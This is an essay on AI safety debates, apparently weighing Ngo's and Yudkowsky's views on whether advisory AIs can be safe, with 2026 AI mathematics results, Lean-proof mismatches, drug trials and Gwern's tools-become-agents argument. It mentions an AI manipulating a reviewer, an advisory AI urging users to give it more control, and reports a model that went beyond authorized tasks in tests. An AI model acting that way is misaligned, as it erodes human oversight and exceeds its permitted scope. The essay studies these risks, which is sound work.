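Others said that even chess isn't a safe task to give an arbitrarily powerful system, which might hoard computing power, armour its servers and drug the grandmaster. Ngo agreed, but said he was asking what some AI that people can build could do safely. He accepted that making AI safe is much harder than chess, but wasn't sure that it is harder than killing everyone. If it is easier, an AI could be able to help make AI safe before it is able to kill everyone. Someone replied that killing everyone ought to be easy, because people can live only in a narrow range of conditions.

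The commenters also argued about how much a finished text can achieve when a person has to act on it. They asked whether a perfect chess book of ordinary length could help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. One was very confident that Carlsen would win, because the beginner would still calculate slowly, forget openings and overlook captures. Another thought the book might teach a hundred new concepts as helpful as "pressure" or "development". The first commenter dropped the objection after hearing about experiments in which well-chosen examples greatly sped up a machine's learning. If such a book is possible for chess, a similar one might make safety researchers much better at their work.

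An author who could predict Carlsen perfectly could beat him with half a page of moves. But those moves would work only because the author could predict how one person would respond, and an AI would need the same ability to manipulate a reviewer. So a short text that people can easily follow isn't necessarily safe.

### Hundreds of new proofs

Mathematics is a good test because Ngo and Yudkowsky both said in 2021 what they expected AI to do there. Ngo thought an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than people without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky thought people who believe this underestimate how much proving theorems has in common with making tools and manipulating people. But he thought a "shallow mind" might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC Conjecture about whole numbers, by memorizing a vast number of proof patterns and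 searching very deeply, though he wasn't sure this would work.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

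On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of results from the same internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes solution. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. If each group corresponds to one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems.

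Only about 42% of the main results have a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

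The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis may also be sound. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying Russian and British press reports, says researchers have since verified it. If so, AI has done the third task on Ngo's list.

These results favour Ngo. Yudkowsky had allowed for one theorem slightly out of reach, but the model produced hundreds of results across most of mathematics. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the October results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, which is much more like a system that answers questions than one that runs a project. The Navier–Stokes solution fits Yudkowsky's expectations better, because it took about ten thousand cooperating agents nearly four days, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*.

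But people can't tell from a correct proof whether the system that wrote it has goals, since Lean accepts a valid proof from any kind of planner. The proofs therefore show that people can safely accept some answers from a very strong search, but not whether they could trust the same system with a hospital plan.

Nor do proofs necessarily help people to understand anything. Yudkowsky had told Ngo he would be extremely interested if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to humans. Safety researchers would need the explanations. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that a Lean proof can differ from the written proof it accompanies. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement about

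x³ − x² − x + 1.

The argument used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model found the right factors and wrote a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might have thought the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one step, the paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. They don't say the written proof is wrong, only that the code doesn't verify it. A reader can therefore be sure of the theorem and still learn a faulty reason for it. OpenAI produced a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems. The number theorist whom 72news.ru calls Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understands that proof even now.

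Mathematics may also not be very isolated. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* notes that new discoveries may have a wide range of applications. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in late October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Whether a faster algorithm is harmless depends on what people can do with it. Lean can confirm that the algorithm works, but it can't determine whether publishing it is wise.

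### Answers that need an experiment

Curing cancer is further down Ngo's list because no program can check a cure, though people can still test one. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern describes an arrangement in which an AI predicts which chemical structures would make useful drugs, and doctors run the trials and decide what to give their patients.

A trial gives some of the assurance about a drug that Lean gives about a proof. The doctors don't have to know how the search found the drug or whether the AI had goals, because they measure what the drug does. This supports the view that a human chooser removes much of the danger, and it fits Ngo's hope that AI could help cure cancer without being very agentic. A drug candidate is also a narrow output, closer to a chess move than to a plan for taking over a records office.

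The protection is weaker than a proof, though. Even if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain serious harm, the drug could still harm nearly one person in 1,000, or almost 5,000 of the five million who later take it. A trial also can't detect a harm that appears ten years later, or one that arises only after someone uses the same chemistry to make a poison. Wentworth's fusion generator, for example, would have passed any trial of whether it produced cheap power.

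Successful drug trials also wouldn't show what happens when the AI plans the whole search for a cure. Zitnik points out that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative, which gives people a reason to let the AI choose the experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. The AI would then have to deal with unpredictable obstacles, which Barnett and Gillen think make a system pursue outcomes. Doctors could still approve each trial, but they might no longer understand what the series of trials was for.

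### Whether people will stop at advice

Even a design that is both useful and safe protects nobody if people abandon it. Gwern thinks they will, for two reasons.

The first is economic. Speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, making the trading program infinitely fast only doubles the overall speed. Suppose the hospital's generator takes nine days to write a plan and the medical director takes one day to review it. Skipping her review saves a tenth of the time. If a better generator needs only an hour, skipping her review makes the process 25 times as fast.

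Something like this happened in chess tournaments that let players use computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked from moves the programs suggested. By around 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This pressure depends on the task. A one-day review hardly delays a plan that takes staff a year to carry out, but it would make hourly instructions impossible. So people are more likely to keep reviewing finished plans than a stream of small decisions.

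Gwern's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that acts can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think and which experiment would be most informative. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself and learning from the results. A system that can act can also choose not to, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as one that can only advise.

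This is a good argument about training, but much of the benefit comes from actions inside a computer. AlphaGo improved by playing simulated games against itself. A theorem prover can try a step, try another if Lean rejects it, and still only propose a proof. Developers could likewise let a plan generator experiment in a simulated hospital while the director runs the real one. The simulation would contain mistakes the generator could exploit, and training on long projects might give it goals, but it wouldn't need control of the real hospital.

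*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan makes the most effective use of everything its user has, including the AI. An AI that only gives advice may therefore advise the user to let it do more. The weekly hospital plan, for example, has staff follow the system's instructions every Monday.

By 2026, AI developers had largely moved in the direction Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the proposed changes as AI came to write most of them.

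Still, people reviewed most of those changes, and the company had chosen to aim for speed. Gwern grants that law and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model went beyond authorized tasks in tests. It is also withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. In both cases, OpenAI accepted a delay that a competitor might have used to get ahead.

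None of this affects whether an advising system is safe. Suppose a hospital has a 1% chance of serious harm each year if it reviews an AI's plans, and a 10% chance if it lets the AI act alone. If a fifth of the hospitals still reviewing plans stop each year and let the AI act alone, about half will have stopped after three years, and the average risk will be 5.4%. The hospitals that still review plans will still have a 1% risk, but a better generator wouldn't bring the average back to 1% unless the others resumed reviewing or the AI became safer when acting alone.

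Yudkowsky's dilemma concerns both whether a plan is useful enough and whether it is safe to choose. He thinks somebody must use AI for a pivotal act because he doesn't expect every developer to hold back. If laws or agreements limited developers to systems that only advise, or delayed the most dangerous systems for decades, an AI could be far too weak to save the world by itself and still be useful.
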